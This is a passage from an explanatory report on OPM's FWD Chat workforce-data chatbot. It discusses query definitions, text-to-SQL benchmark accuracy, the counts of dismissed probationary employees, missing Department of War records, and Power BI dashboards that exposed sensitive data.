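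| August 2025 | Rehire | Yes | Yes | | |
| October 2025 | New hire | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| December 2025 | Transfer | Yes | | Yes | |
| January 2026 | New hire | | | Yes | |
| May 2026 | New hire | | | Yes | |
| **Total** | | **5** | **4** | **4** | **2** |

Each query is valid and answers a different question. The count is 4 for both fiscal years, but nobody is counted in both, so getting the same number twice would not confirm that it was the right one.

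The table includes fiscal 2026 because FWD Chat opened a week after that year ended. To a user who thinks in fiscal years, "last year" in October 2026 would most naturally have meant fiscal 2026. But OPM had not yet released the September data, so an answer in October could have covered only eleven months of it.

The figure of 2 would be harder to get from OPM's real files. The unofficial guide lists four categories of accession. One is transfers, and the other three are appointments to the competitive service (which follows the standard civil service hiring rules), the excepted service (which is exempt from them), and the Senior Executive Service (top managers). There is no category for rehires, so a query that removed only the transfers would still count the person rehired in August and return 3.

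Removing transfers may not remove everyone who already worked for the government, either. Under the definitions in OPM's *FedScope Accessions Cube*, a guide to data for fiscal years 2015 to 2019, someone who moved between agencies counted as a new hire if the old or new job was in the excepted service. If OPM still codes accessions this way, filtering by category cannot isolate people who are new to government.

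Filtering for zero years of service to find newcomers wouldn't fully solve this, because OPM includes some military service in that column. The filter would leave out veterans starting their first civilian job.

The most useful answer to the sample question would include the definition it used, as in "Agencies recorded 5 accessions in calendar year 2025, including 2 transfers." A user who wanted something else could then see the difference and ask again.

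### Errors a reader can catch

FWD Chat's "How was this generated?" panel lets users compare the query with what they meant to ask. How much this helps depends on the kind of error and on what they already know.

| Error | Example | Who could catch it from the query |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong table | Counting rows in Employment | Anyone who knows what the three tables contain |
| Wrong period | Using fiscal 2025 when the user meant calendar 2025 | Most readers, from the dates |
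| Wrong category | Including transfers when the user wanted only people new to government | Readers who know that accessions include transfers |
| Wrong code | Filtering on another agency's code, or on a retired one | Readers who look the code up |
| Wrong description | Calling all accessions "new hires" | Readers who compare the sentence with the query and know OPM's definitions |

Even without seeing the query, users can often tell that the chatbot has used the wrong table because the result is far too large. For example, adding up all the Employment rows for 2025 would give more than 24 million.

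A missing filter is harder to spot than a wrong one. The query above doesn't filter on transfers, and a reader who doesn't know that the table includes them has no reason to check. Staff in an agency's human resources office would probably think of transfers at once, but a journalist on a deadline might not.

Even people who read SQL well have to look codes up in OPM's data standards to check them. The unofficial guide lists two-letter codes for the categories of accession, and a query that used AC instead of AD would run normally. Agency codes also change. OPM retired IN27 in its release of 2 September 2026 and reinstated it two weeks later. Queries are easier to check if they filter on names, which the files provide alongside many of the codes.

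Someone with programming skills can also repeat the count. According to OPM's *API Access*, a month of accessions is at most about one megabyte, so a whole year is a small download. Repeating the count would confirm that the database had counted correctly, but not that the query used the right definition, and even a correct query gives the wrong total if the data is incomplete.

### Right numbers with the wrong description

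A correct number can still be described incorrectly. OPM's own page on workforce changes calls accessions "new hires to government", which leaves out transfers. Its homepage correctly describes them as "new hires and transfers into agencies".

The wording does little harm on that page because the main figure is accessions minus separations. A transfer adds one to each, so transfers cancel out across the government as a whole. But a count of accessions alone includes transfers. If FWD Chat used the same phrase for that count, it would describe all five people in the calendar-year example as new hires, when only two were.

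The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, warns in *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) that a figure that reaches the public through a chatbot can lose its reference period, a footnote about revisions or the notes on method. Users need those details to judge whether the figure answers their question.

One of FWD Chat's sample prompts asks about average pay by state, but OPM redacts the salaries and locations of many employees. OPM warns Table Builder users that the average may not represent everyone. According to the unofficial guide, about 48 percent of Employment rows have no state. In the 2025 accessions file, OPM also listed some people who worked in Maryland, Virginia and West Virginia under the District of Columbia. A query could correctly average the remaining rows for Virginia, but calling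 the result "the average federal salary in Virginia" would be misleading.

The redactions can also produce a wrong number. The salary column contains the word "REDACTED" in place of some figures, and some databases treat text as zero when they calculate an average. Unless the query excludes those rows, the average could be much too low. A reader would need to know both SQL and OPM's files to notice the error.

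### How often models write the right query

Researchers test text-to-SQL systems with benchmarks, which are sets of questions about databases. Each question comes with a query that a person has written and judged correct. A system usually gets credit for a question if its own query returns the same result.

BIRD is one of the most widely used tests of turning questions into database queries. It has 12,751 pairs of questions and queries and 95 databases, on subjects ranging from hockey to health care, according to its paper, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 54.89 percent in July 2023, and the best system a year later scored 71.83 percent. Both had hints, such as definitions of terms in the question. Google Cloud later reported 76.13 percent in a category for single models, which restricts the extra software that many entrants add. Data engineers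 and database students scored 92.96 percent.

These scores are hard to interpret because many of the questions or their answer keys contain errors. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) checked 498 questions from BIRD and found errors in 263 of the questions or their keys (52.8 percent). In Spider 2.0-Snow, a benchmark with much larger databases, it found errors in 76 of the 121 questions whose keys are public (62.8 percent). An AI agent flagged suspicious cases, and people with SQL expertise made the final decisions.

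The most common errors came from misunderstanding the data. In one BIRD database, for instance, a table of schools also contained school districts. Several answer keys for questions about schools did not filter out the districts, because the annotators had marked the relevant column as not useful. A query on Accessions that should leave out transfers could fail in the same way.

Some other errors involved dates and definitions. Four Spider keys used date ranges that ended at the start of the last day, so they missed almost all of that day's records. Three BIRD keys treated "K-12", which includes kindergarten, as grades 1 to 12. The error count also includes ambiguous questions, such as one about a "doctor's diagnosis" when two tables had a diagnosis column.

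To find out how much this mattered, Jin and Zhu took 100 random questions from BIRD, corrected the 48 that had errors, and rescored 16 open-source systems. One system, CHESS, rose from 62 to 81 percent and from seventh place to a tie for first. The system that had been first fell to seventh. Another system lost points partly because some of its wrong answers had matched mistakes in the answer key and been marked correct.

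Other audits have found different error rates. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a team that spent 15 days checking BIRD's development set by hand and corrected 412 of its 1,534 examples, or about 27 percent, compared with 48 percent in Jin and Zhu's sample from the same set. The teams probably had different standards for what counts as an error. Even with the lower rate, a lead of a few points on BIRD means little.

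The older, simpler Spider benchmark has similar faults. *GBV-SQL* (2025) reported 245 errors in Spider's development set, 183 of them in questions that the team's own system had failed. The system scored 96.5 percent on the remaining questions. The team chose which questions to exclude, so this score may be a little generous, but it suggests that models do very well when the questions are clear and the answer keys are correct.

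Most benchmarks accept only one answer, so a system gets no credit for asking what the user meant. *BIRD-INTERACT* has 600 tasks with ambiguous requests and lets the model question a simulated user before writing the query. For OPM's sample question, a system could ask whether the user means calendar or fiscal year and whether to include transfers.

### Tests with official statistics

*StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), found that general chatbots "frequently provide dangerously 'reasonable' but incorrect figures" when they give official statistics without querying the source. In one test, the researchers entered the same prompt ten times in one conversation, asking for the economic growth rates of seven large economies from 2018 to 2025, according to Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics*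 (2026).

The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) reports similar results from a British trial. Most tools gave a wrong answer or refused to answer, and repeating a question often changed the answer.

The IMF's system, also called StatGPT, has the same basic design as FWD Chat, but its model writes queries for the APIs of statistical agencies. Tebrake and colleagues say this method retrieves the exact published figure "every time". It prevents the model from making up a number, but the model could still retrieve the exact figure for the wrong year.

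*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) measured how often such mistakes happen. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 received 30 questions about data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, and wrote Python programs to fetch the answers from Eurostat's API. An answer counted as exact only if the program ran, used the right dataset and filters, and returned the right values, unit and format. Each question had three runs under each of four conditions, or 360 runs in total.

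| What the model received | Exact answers | Wrong answers among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the name of the dataset | 27.8% | 64.8% |
| The same, plus a description of the dataset | 51.1% | 33.3% |
| The description, up to three attempts and error messages | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| The description and up to three attempts, without error messages | 76.7% | 20.7% |

The description of the dataset, which listed the codes and explained what they meant, reduced the number of answers with wrong filters from 39 in 90 runs to 4. OPM could help its model in the same way by supplying its definitions of accessions and the fiscal year along with the column names.

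Extra attempts also helped, but mostly with technical problems. With only one attempt, a safety check rejected 15 of the 90 programs because they loaded a forbidden Python module, and 6 more failed for other technical reasons. Retrying fixed most of these failures and worked just as well without an error message.

Even with three attempts, about one in five programs that ran gave a wrong answer with no sign that it was wrong. Necula calls these silent errors. Many had the wrong format or unit, which would matter less in a simple count of employees. The study classified each answer only by its first fault. In the condition with error messages, that fault was wrong filters or wrong values in only 6 of the 90 runs, though some of the others may also have had wrong values.

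Scoring can create apparent errors. In an earlier version of the test, the instructions left out the format that the scoring program required for labeling rankings and units. The condition with error messages scored 23.4 points lower in that version, and many of the answers marked wrong had the correct figures.

The test also showed how much a model's answers can vary. The last two conditions began with identical prompts, but in 24 of 90 pairs of runs, one answer was exact and the other was not. If FWD Chat varies similarly, two people who type the same question could get different queries and different numbers, so it is worth saving the query with any figure published from FWD Chat.

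### Why these scores do not apply directly to FWD Chat

None of these tests used GPT-5.6 on OPM's data, and their tasks differ from FWD Chat's in ways that could make FWD Chat more or less accurate than the systems tested.

FWD Chat's task is easier in some respects. The public Employment, Accessions and Separations files have just over 30 columns each, while the databases in Spider 2.0-Snow average more than 800. FWD Chat also cannot combine tables, which rules out some common mistakes. For example, several of the Spider answer keys were wrong because the query counted rows that had been duplicated by joining two tables.

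The chatbot's task is harder in other ways. BIRD gives most systems hints, and Necula named the dataset in every question. But a visitor to OPM's website may not know which dataset they need, and may leave out the year or use an agency's nickname. Necula also switched off Claude's step-by-step reasoning. OPM's chatbot may use different settings, and a model that reasons before it writes a query might do better.

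Accuracy in practice also depends on what people ask. OPM can check its sample prompts in advance, so if most visitors use those, FWD Chat could be far more reliable than a benchmark score would suggest. Unusual questions that need several filters and obscure codes would be much harder to answer correctly.

A test of FWD Chat itself would need carefully written answer keys. For the question about hiring last year, a key that accepted only 5 would mark other valid counts as wrong. A fairer key would accept a count based on any reasonable interpretation that the chatbot stated clearly, and would reject 5 if the chatbot said that all five people were new to government.

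## The question about dismissed probationary employees

Bernhard Kluger, an OPM official during the Obama administration, found that FWD Chat could not provide the number of probationary employees the government terminated in 2025. Kluger gave FedScoop this example shortly after the chatbot's release. The dismissals were among the most disputed staff cuts that year, and OPM was directly involved in them.

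### The dismissals and the lawsuits

Probationary employees, who include new hires and newly promoted supervisors and managers, have not yet completed the service that makes their appointment final. The probationary period generally lasts one or two years, and GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026) explains that employees have limited job protections during it. Before 2025, an agency deciding whether to keep a probationary employee had to consider whether the person's performance and conduct were unsatisfactory.

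In January 2025, OPM told agencies to identify their probationary employees and decide whom to keep. Agencies began dismissing probationary employees in February. In a March update, OPM said it was not directing agencies to take any specific performance-based action and that the decisions were theirs.

Two federal district courts paused the dismissals and ordered about 20 agencies to reinstate people, but higher courts suspended both orders. One of the lawsuits, brought by Maryland and other states, ended after an appeals court found in September 2025 that the states had no standing to sue. In the other, brought by a federal employees' union, a California court ruled the same month that OPM had no authority to direct other agencies to fire their probationary employees. The government appealed, and the case was still open in June 2026.

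The rules have since become less favorable to probationary employees. An April 2025 executive order requires agencies to certify, before an employee's probation ends, that they want to keep that person. An OPM rule that took effect on 2 September 2026 left dismissed employees with very little recourse, according to the legislative news site Legis1. Under OPM's original proposal, OPM would have decided their appeals in place of an independent board.

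### Three counts from GAO

The best counts come from GAO, which published three in 2026:

| Published | Coverage | What GAO counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 23 large agencies, January to June 2025 | Terminations during a probationary or trial period | 4,495 |
| 9 June | 11 agencies with health or safety missions, calendar 2025 | All involuntary departures of probationary employees | About 9,400 |
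| 17 June | 22 large agencies, January 2025 to early January 2026 | Terminations during a probationary or trial period | 6,697 |

GAO's figure of 6,697 is the closest answer to Kluger's question. It comes from the agencies' own reports and excludes the Small Business Administration and USAID. GAO's February count also excludes the Small Business Administration but includes USAID.

The figure of about 9,400 is higher even though it covers half as many agencies, partly because it includes layoffs and other involuntary departures. GAO calculated that about 53,000 probationary employees left the 11 agencies in 2025, 17.8 percent of them involuntarily. Most of the others resigned or retired, so giving 53,000 as the number fired would be badly wrong.

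GAO also used a broader definition of "probationary" for that count. It relied on OPM's tenure groups, which combine people in probationary or trial periods with those on "conditional" appointments. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, employees in the standard civil service generally need at least three years of service to gain career tenure, but a new hire's probation usually lasts one year. Someone hired in March 2023 could have finished probation in March 2024 and still been counted as probationary in GAO's analysis of 2025.

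None of the three figures is a reliable count of everyone who received a dismissal notice. The Department of Agriculture, the first-named defendant in the states' lawsuit, reported only 42 probationary terminations for January to March 2025, possibly because it canceled the dismissal records of people it took back. GAO could not determine how many of the employees in its counts had later returned to their agencies.

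Some people also resigned before their dismissal took effect. OPM's *Separations by Other than Retirement*, a chapter of its guide to personnel records, gives an example. A supervisor asks to terminate a probationary employee on 16 July, and the employee then resigns, effective at the end of that workday. Because the termination would not take effect until midnight, the agency records a resignation, and a count of terminations would miss that employee.

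### Why FWD Chat may have failed

Agencies do record these dismissals. When they process one, they use action code 385, which means a termination during a probationary or trial period. If FWD Chat's Separations table had a column for the action code, the query would be simple:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM separations
WHERE nature_of_action_code = '385'
  AND personnel_action_effective_date_yyyymm
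      BETWEEN 202501 AND 202512;
```

The name `nature_of_action_code` is invented, and the public file may have no such column. The unofficial *OPM Federal Workforce Data Portal* lists a category called "Termination" but no column for probation, the action code or the legal authority. However, it lists only some of the file's 33 columns, and it describes data through November 2025.

The "Termination" category alone would not answer the question, because agencies also dismiss employees who have finished probation. The 22 agencies in GAO's data reported 39,848 other terminations and removals in 2025, including some temporary appointments that had expired. A chatbot that counted every termination could give a figure several times too high.

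If the chatbot's table includes tenure, the model could also have answered by counting terminations in the tenure group that contains probationary employees. GAO used the tenure groups to identify these employees, and OPM added data on them to its website in March 2026.

But the model may not have identified tenure as the relevant field. OPM defines tenure as the group an employee belongs to for the purposes of a layoff, and the definition does not mention probation. The model could also have identified the field and correctly rejected it as too broad.

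It is unclear which of these explanations is right. Users can look for the relevant columns in OPM's downloadable data dictionary, which defines every field in the three public files. They could also ask FWD Chat for the number of 2025 terminations by tenure group. If it produced a table, the field would be available, and the problem with Kluger's question would more likely be in translating "probationary" to "tenure".

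Anyone who uses tenure as a substitute should also check the code definitions agencies used in 2025. OPM retired one of the four tenure codes and updated the other three in November 2026, so the current definitions may not match.

### Five reasons for a missing answer

A question can go unanswered for very different reasons, and better software would fix only some of them.

| Reason | Example | What would have to change |
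|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the fact | How many probationary employees did agencies dismiss for poor performance? | Agencies would have to record their reasons |
| OPM has the data but does not publish them | How many employees took a training course last year? | OPM would have to publish training records |
| OPM publishes the data only as a chart | How has the use of administrative leave changed? | OPM would have to publish record-level data or connect the chatbot to the chart |
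| The answer needs two tables | What percentage of the Department of Energy's staff left in 2025? | FWD Chat would have to combine Separations with Employment |
| The question asks for an opinion | Should agencies have dismissed these employees? | OPM would have to drop its rule against commentary |

The question about poor performance can't be answered from the personnel records because of OPM's own instructions. When an agency dismisses someone without appeal rights for conduct or performance, OPM forbids it to put its reasons on the official forms or in the person's personnel folder. The agency may keep relevant facts in a separate file for two years in case the person claims unemployment benefits. Adding more columns to the public files would not produce a statistic on poor performance, because any such facts are scattered across these separate files.

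Training records are different because agencies already send them to OPM, but OPM leaves them off the website. The demographic fields that OPM removed are another example of data it has but doesn't publish.

OPM's *EHRI Data Standards* shows that agencies also report the hours of administrative leave each employee used in a pay period. The public gets this information and federal recruitment data only through charts. Users who get no answer from FWD Chat can still open the relevant chart, filter it and export the figures as a CSV file.

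#### Questions that need two tables

OPM wants FWD Chat to be able to combine tables, according to Starr. Until then, users can sometimes ask for the parts separately and do the arithmetic themselves.

Answering the question about the Department of Energy requires three numbers. In GAO's analysis, the Separations data show that 3,100 people left the department in 2025. The Employment data show a headcount of 17,607 at the end of 2024 and 14,955 a year later, for an average of 16,281. Dividing the departures by the average headcount gives a departure rate of 19 percent. The rate among the department's probationary employees was about 34 percent.

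People who use OPM's Table Builder face a similar restriction, since they must choose one dataset before building a table. They would have to make separate tables for Employment and Separations and combine the results in a spreadsheet.

The public files have no employee ID numbers to match hires with departures, so even a chatbot that could combine tables could not calculate how many of the people hired in January 2024 had lost their jobs by the end of February 2025.

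Kluger's question is only about departures, so answering it does not require two tables. If the public file lacks both the action code and the tenure group, the chatbot did not answer because OPM has not published the necessary field.

A useful error message would tell the user which of these problems had occurred. For Kluger's question, FWD Chat could reply that it can count all terminations but cannot separate out the probationary ones, and perhaps link to GAO's figures. If it replied only that it could not answer, the user might think that rewording the question would help, or that the government had never counted the dismissals.

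### Kluger's criticism and OPM's plans

Kluger told FedScoop that he was "impressed and appreciative" of OPM's commitment to open and accessible data, but said he did not see the same commitment to evidence-based policy or to a dialogue with the public.

Starr told FedScoop that "unanswered questions tell us what to improve next." By that reasoning, OPM can use a failed question about probationary dismissals to identify a field or definition to add. OPM's November release notes list no new field of this kind.

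Adding the field would address Kluger's specific complaint but not the broader one. A count of terminations cannot show why OPM wanted agencies to review their probationary employees, or whether the agencies work better without the people they dismissed. OPM would have to answer those questions itself, and FWD Chat is an unsuitable place to do so because it has a rule against commentary.

Some relevant evidence is also outside OPM's files. In January 2026, Trump said that many of the federal employees who lost their jobs had found private-sector work at much higher salaries. But Federal News Network's *Many fired probationary employees have not ‘moved on,’ survey shows* (2026) reported on a survey of dismissed probationary employees in which 68 percent of those who had started new jobs said they earned less than they had in government. The survey may not represent everyone who was out of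 work, but OPM's separation records don't show what people earned afterward because they end when a person leaves.

Published data can still support the kind of scrutiny that Kluger wants. In a study requested by members of Congress, GAO used the tenure data on OPM's website to show that about 19 percent of probationary employees left the 11 agencies in 2025, compared with 15 percent of all employees. At the Department of the Interior, probationary employees left at a lower rate than employees overall, about 22 percent compared with nearly 31 percent.

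### Requesting the records from OPM

People who want data that OPM does not publish can file a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to seek federal records. OPM lists these requests as one way to obtain EHRI data.

Someone pursuing Kluger's question could ask for the number of separations with action code 385 that took effect in calendar year 2025, by agency and month. Using the code would avoid the confusion over what "probationary" means. They could also ask how many of those separations agencies later canceled, since reinstatements may explain some of the low figures.

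People can request records through OPM's online portal, which requires a Login.gov account, or through the government-wide site FOIA.gov. The heads of OPM's offices make the final decisions on initial requests for records from their own programs, according to OPM's *Chief of Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Officer’s Report 2026* (2026). On its *Freedom of Information Act* page, OPM warns of "prolonged delays" even in acknowledging requests.

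The news organization ProPublica reported that OPM had more than 1,600 requests in its backlog at the end of fiscal year 2025, seven times as many as a year earlier. A simple request took more than 84 days on average, twice as long as the year before. At that pace, a request sent on the day FWD Chat was released would get an answer at the end of December.

The delays followed cuts to the staff who handle such requests. OPM has lost 12 information specialists since the start of the second Trump administration, seven of them through layoffs, and has hired one. In early July 2026 a ProPublica reporter tried to request human resources data, but OPM's portal did not work. An email to the agency's listed FOIA contact produced an automatic reply from someone who had left. The reporter eventually submitted the request through the government-wide site, and OPM's portal was working again by 23 July.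 The reporter was still waiting for the records when ProPublica published the account.

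## The missing Department of War records

On 5 August 2026, OPM published its June workforce data without about 83,000 records from the Department of War. The department had changed how it processed its data, and some of its files had not reached OPM in time. The people in the missing records had not left their jobs.

OPM published the rest on schedule and added the late records over the next two months. A similar but smaller gap appeared in the September data, the first new data OPM released after FWD Chat opened.

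### How the gap closed and another opened

Some agencies send their files to OPM through another organization, which OPM calls a provider. For example, OPM's *Data Quality* lists the Defense Logistics Agency as the provider for the Defense Contract Management Agency. The Department of Agriculture sends records for parts of the Departments of Labor and Homeland Security. A problem at one provider can therefore leave many organizations with missing records. In August, OPM listed 33 parts of the Department of War as having missing records.

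The release notes give this history:

| Release in 2026 | Status (who was employed) | Dynamics (personnel actions) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August | June data lack about 83,000 records | Some June files missing |
| 2 September | 77,743 June records restored, about 6,211 still missing | Defense Logistics Agency files missing for June and July |
| 7 October | June data complete | The department's records match the expected count for 2026 |
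| 4 November | September data lack about 10,000 records | September data lack about 1,700 records |

The two Status figures from 2 September add up to 83,954, so OPM's first estimate of 83,000 missing records was slightly low. The figures also show that the missing records were mainly or entirely Status records.

Most of the 58 organizations affected by September's Status gap belong to the Army, including the Office of the Secretary of the Army. The Dynamics gap came from the second of two files the Defense Logistics Agency was due to send for the month. It affected 52 organizations, many of them in the Air Force. OPM said each dataset would be complete after the provider's next successful submission, but no new release had followed by 23 November.

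FWD Chat opened on the day OPM completed the June headcount, so the public presumably never received an answer from it that left out the 83,000 records. People who asked about September did receive answers based on incomplete data.

### Why the dataset matters

A hypothetical department has 1,000 employees at the end of May. In June, 10 people join and 20 leave, so 990 remain. One provider handles the records of 200 of the original employees, including 5 who leave, and of 2 who join, so it should report 197 employees at the end of June. The table shows what OPM would publish if some of that provider's files were missing.

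| Missing files | Headcount at the end of June | Change in headcount | Accessions | Separations | Accessions minus separations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 990 | -10 | 10 | 20 | -10 |
| Status | 793 | -207 | 10 | 20 | -10 |
| Dynamics | 990 | -10 | 8 | 15 | -7 |
| Both | 793 | -207 | 8 | 15 | -7 |

Without the Status file, the headcount omits 197 people who are still at work. When the file arrives, they are counted again, although no one has rehired them. Without the Dynamics file, the headcount is correct but some arrivals and departures are missing.

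The two datasets can therefore serve as a rough check on each other. If a headcount falls by 207 but only 20 people have left, something is probably wrong with the data. A user can ask FWD Chat separately for the two headcounts, the accessions and the separations. The numbers rarely match exactly, partly because people also enter and leave the workforce data in other ways, but a gap as large as June's would be obvious.

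A gap in the Dynamics data is harder to notice because it usually makes a number only a little too small. It also affects OPM's published running total of accessions minus separations since 20 January 2025, which was -258,108 while September's data was incomplete. The correct total would be about -259,800 if all 1,700 missing records were separations, or about -256,400 if they were all accessions. The real error is probably smaller, since Dynamics also includes promotions, awards and other actions that do not change the size of the workforce.

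### A fall that did not happen

Suppose that someone had compared the May and June headcounts in August, using a query like this one, with invented names for the table and column:

```sql
SELECT month, COUNT(*)
FROM employment
WHERE month IN ('2026-05', '2026-06')
GROUP BY month;
```

The result would have included a false drop of about 83,000 people, or 4 percent of the roughly 2.08 million employees in the data when the website opened in January, even though the query is correct and the database would have counted every row it had.

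Haddad calculated that the permanent workforce shrank by about 20,000 in the first eight months of 2026. The false drop in June would have been about four times as large. A reader who remembered the 2025 cuts could easily have mistaken it for another wave of departures.

The error would have been proportionally larger for the Department of War alone. According to OPM's *Workforce Size & Composition*, the department employed 33.2 percent of the 2,017,021 people in the September data, or about 670,000. Losing 83,000 records would make the department appear to shrink by about 12 percent in a month.

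September's gap is much smaller, at about 0.5 percent of the government-wide headcount. Adding the missing records would bring the total to about 2,027,000 and the department's share to 33.5 percent. The gap matters little for a rough headcount but far more for a comparison of August with September, because the 10,000 missing records equal about four times the average monthly decline in Haddad's figures.

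Missing records can also change figures for agencies that reported everything. In a workforce of 2,030,000, an agency with 200,000 employees has 9.9 percent of the total. If 83,000 records were missing from other agencies, its calculated share would rise to 10.3 percent, even though its own headcount would be correct.

How much the missing records change an average depends on which employees are missing. If the missing 4 percent of employees earned 10 percent more than everyone else, leaving them out would lower the government-wide average salary by about 0.4 percent. The average for one occupation could change much more if many of its members worked in the affected organizations.

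### OPM's warnings and checks

When the website opened, OPM promised release notes that would identify missing submissions and flag possible problems with the data. Its notes on the Department of War give the approximate number of missing records and list every affected organization, but only by code. Readers have to look up "ARSA" to learn that it means the Office of the Secretary of the Army.

OPM also put an "Incomplete Data" banner at the top of its download page and its pages of charts. The banner says the September gap affects both Status and Dynamics, and it links to the release notes. It does not give the number of missing records, so readers cannot tell from the banner how large the gap is. It also says that data from outside the department are unaffected, which is true of other agencies' own counts but not of their shares of the government-wide total.

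The Data Quality page has a chart of missing files, which users can switch to a table that names the providers. The chart shows the percentage of files received each month, not the percentage of employees covered, so the figure could remain high even if a provider with tens of thousands of employees were missing.

OPM's automated checks look for errors in the records it receives, such as an invalid code or a salary that isn't a number. They don't cover records that never arrived. OPM publishes the results for the most important fields when more than 3 percent of an organization's records fail a check.

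The published error rates can also be misleading. One office at the Department of Veterans Affairs had a rate of 100 percent because it had only two records and both failed. At the Interior Department's Marine Minerals Administration, 69 of 71 personnel records for August 2026 failed because the organization's code, IN27, was invalid. OPM had briefly retired that code a few days before the August files were due, so the failures probably resulted from that change rather than from mistakes in 69 separate records.

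OPM says that agencies are ultimately responsible for the quality of their data, but OPM itself decides to publish on schedule without the late files. For June, waiting for every Status record would have delayed the headcount for the whole government from 5 August to 7 October. That would have been a long delay for people interested in the Department of Agriculture or the Peace Corps, whose data were unaffected. Publishing on time was the better choice, but users need to see the warnings to avoid being misled by the incomplete data.

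### Late records that get no banner

A month's data can also be incomplete without a special notice. According to Haddad, agencies have been slow to report both hires and departures. Haddad counted about 76,000 permanent hires from January to August 2026 and expected the total to reach about 82,000 once late records arrived. If that estimate is right, a count made in October would be about 7 percent too low.

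OPM reported no other significant quality problems when it released the August data, but it may regard some late reporting as normal. A recent count of hires or departures may still change even if no banner appears. Counts for older months are generally more reliable because agencies have had more time to report.

Late records can also explain why two official figures differ. GAO (2026) warned that its workforce data might not exactly match OPM's because the two differ in period covered, collection date and method. A mismatch between FWD Chat's answer and a GAO report therefore does not prove that the chatbot wrote a bad query.

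### Whether FWD Chat repeats the warnings

A gap in OPM's data can also affect FWD Chat's answers, but it is unknown whether the chatbot warns users about it. OPM's description of the "How was this generated?" panel does not mention missing records or file versions. OPM has not said how soon the chatbot starts using a file after OPM republishes it.

A count of September employees would return a number with no warning, because the Employment table has no rows for the missing employees. OPM would have to give the model the relevant release notes or have other software add a notice to the answer. Using other software would be more reliable, because the notice could appear automatically whenever a query included Department of War data for September, and the model could not omit or reword it.

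Until OPM explains how the chatbot handles gaps, users should check the release notes themselves. They can also ask for the same comparison without the Department of War, which covers only about two-thirds of the workforce but avoids the missing records. If the government-wide headcount falls sharply but the headcount excluding the department barely changes, the missing records probably explain the drop.

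### What to record when quoting an answer

Anyone who quotes a figure from FWD Chat should record three details along with the query:

- the date of the answer
- the month or months the data cover
- the version of each file, from OPM's download page

Readers can use the month to find the relevant warning in the release notes. The date and version help them work out whether OPM has changed the data since. OPM numbers its Employment, Accessions and Separations files separately, so the version must match both the dataset and the month, and a comparison of May with June needs two version numbers.

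A careful note on the September headcount could read: "2,017,021 employees in September 2026, from version 1 of OPM's Employment file, published 4 November 2026. About 10,000 Department of War records are missing." The date of the chatbot's answer would appear beside the note. If OPM later publishes version 2 with a higher number, readers will know the likely reason.

A new version of a file does not always contain new counts, though. In October OPM republished its files for every month back to January 2010, partly to improve the descriptions of union bargaining units. OPM explains such changes in its release notes, which it advises users to check every month. It also advises them to note version dates when citing data.

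Someone who saved the date but not the version can narrow down the version by searching OPM's API for files published on or before that day. The search doesn't show whether FWD Chat was already using those files.

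## The dashboards withdrawn in December 2026

On 1 December, Heckman (2026) reported in *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information* that OPM had disabled public access to two dashboards (web pages of interactive charts). An OPM spokesperson called this a precaution "while reviewing the underlying data and the extent to which they were accessible."

Abigail Haddad, the data scientist who had tested FWD Chat before its release, discovered the problem. In November, Haddad wanted the raw data behind an OPM dashboard on federal hiring outcomes, according to FedScoop's *A Microsoft dashboard can provide access to underlying data* (2026). The dashboard ran on Power BI, Microsoft's software for turning data into charts. With help from Anthropic's Claude, Haddad found that the public could obtain the data behind the charts. Haddad got the data and notified OPM.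 Nothing in this first dataset looked alarming, so the dashboard may not be one of the two that OPM later disabled.

### Hidden columns

A chart usually needs only a small part of the table behind it. To plot juvenile court cases by month, for example, a county needs only the date of each case. If its staff load a file that also contains names and birth dates, the chart looks the same, but anyone who can access the table can read the names and birth dates too.

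Haddad then found nearly 50 government dashboards that left their data open in this way and had column names that looked sensitive. Their subjects included public housing residents, veterans, juveniles and crime victims. Haddad notified the agencies and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the government's computer systems.

Fifty is not the number of confirmed exposures. A column called "name" could be empty or contain the names of offices. FedScoop's publisher repeated some of the findings without retrieving individual records, which confirmed that the data were accessible but not what every column contained. For that, it had to ask the dashboards' owners:

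| Owner | Subject of the dashboard | Was personal information accessible? | What the owner did |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of Utah | Assessments of the danger to domestic violence victims | Yes | Took it down, investigated and found no sign that anyone had taken data |
| El Paso County, Texas | Juvenile justice statistics | Yes | Took it down, investigated and began notifying individuals |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Health program for people with conditions related to the 9/11 attacks | Possibly | Took it down in November and was still investigating in December |
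| Department of Veterans Affairs | Not specified | The department has not said so | Removed it |
| OPM | Not specified | OPM has not said so | Disabled two dashboards |

FedScoop counts the CDC's health program among three confirmed exposures, but the CDC said only that personal information "may have been" accessible. It had no evidence that anyone had misused the data. CDC's *Program Statistics* lists enrollment applications, medical claims and pharmacy claims as sources for the program's statistics dashboard. If that is the dashboard the CDC withdrew, it drew on highly sensitive records, though the published dataset may have included only a small part of them.

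### Whose mistake it was

Microsoft says that making the underlying dataset public is a feature of Power BI, and that the data's owner is responsible for keeping personal information out of it. It took the same position in 2024, when the technology site TechRadar reported the problem. Haddad told FedScoop that "at this kind of scale, it's a design problem" rather than one person's mistake.

Microsoft is right that each owner could have prevented the exposure by deleting the unneeded columns before publishing. But a state and a county, presumably with no staff in common, made the same mistake without realizing it, which suggests the software does too little to warn people. The strength of Haddad's argument also depends on how many dashboards there were to check, since fifty problems among 500 would be much stronger evidence of bad design than fifty among 50,000.

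CISA's 2023 advice on Power BI does not appear to mention that publishing a dashboard could make its data available. After the discovery, two organizations that advise state and local governments and schools on technology sent their members guidance on handling sensitive data. Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security, which runs one of the two, told FedScoop that "the real risk is assuming hidden data is protected data."

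### Why FWD Chat is different

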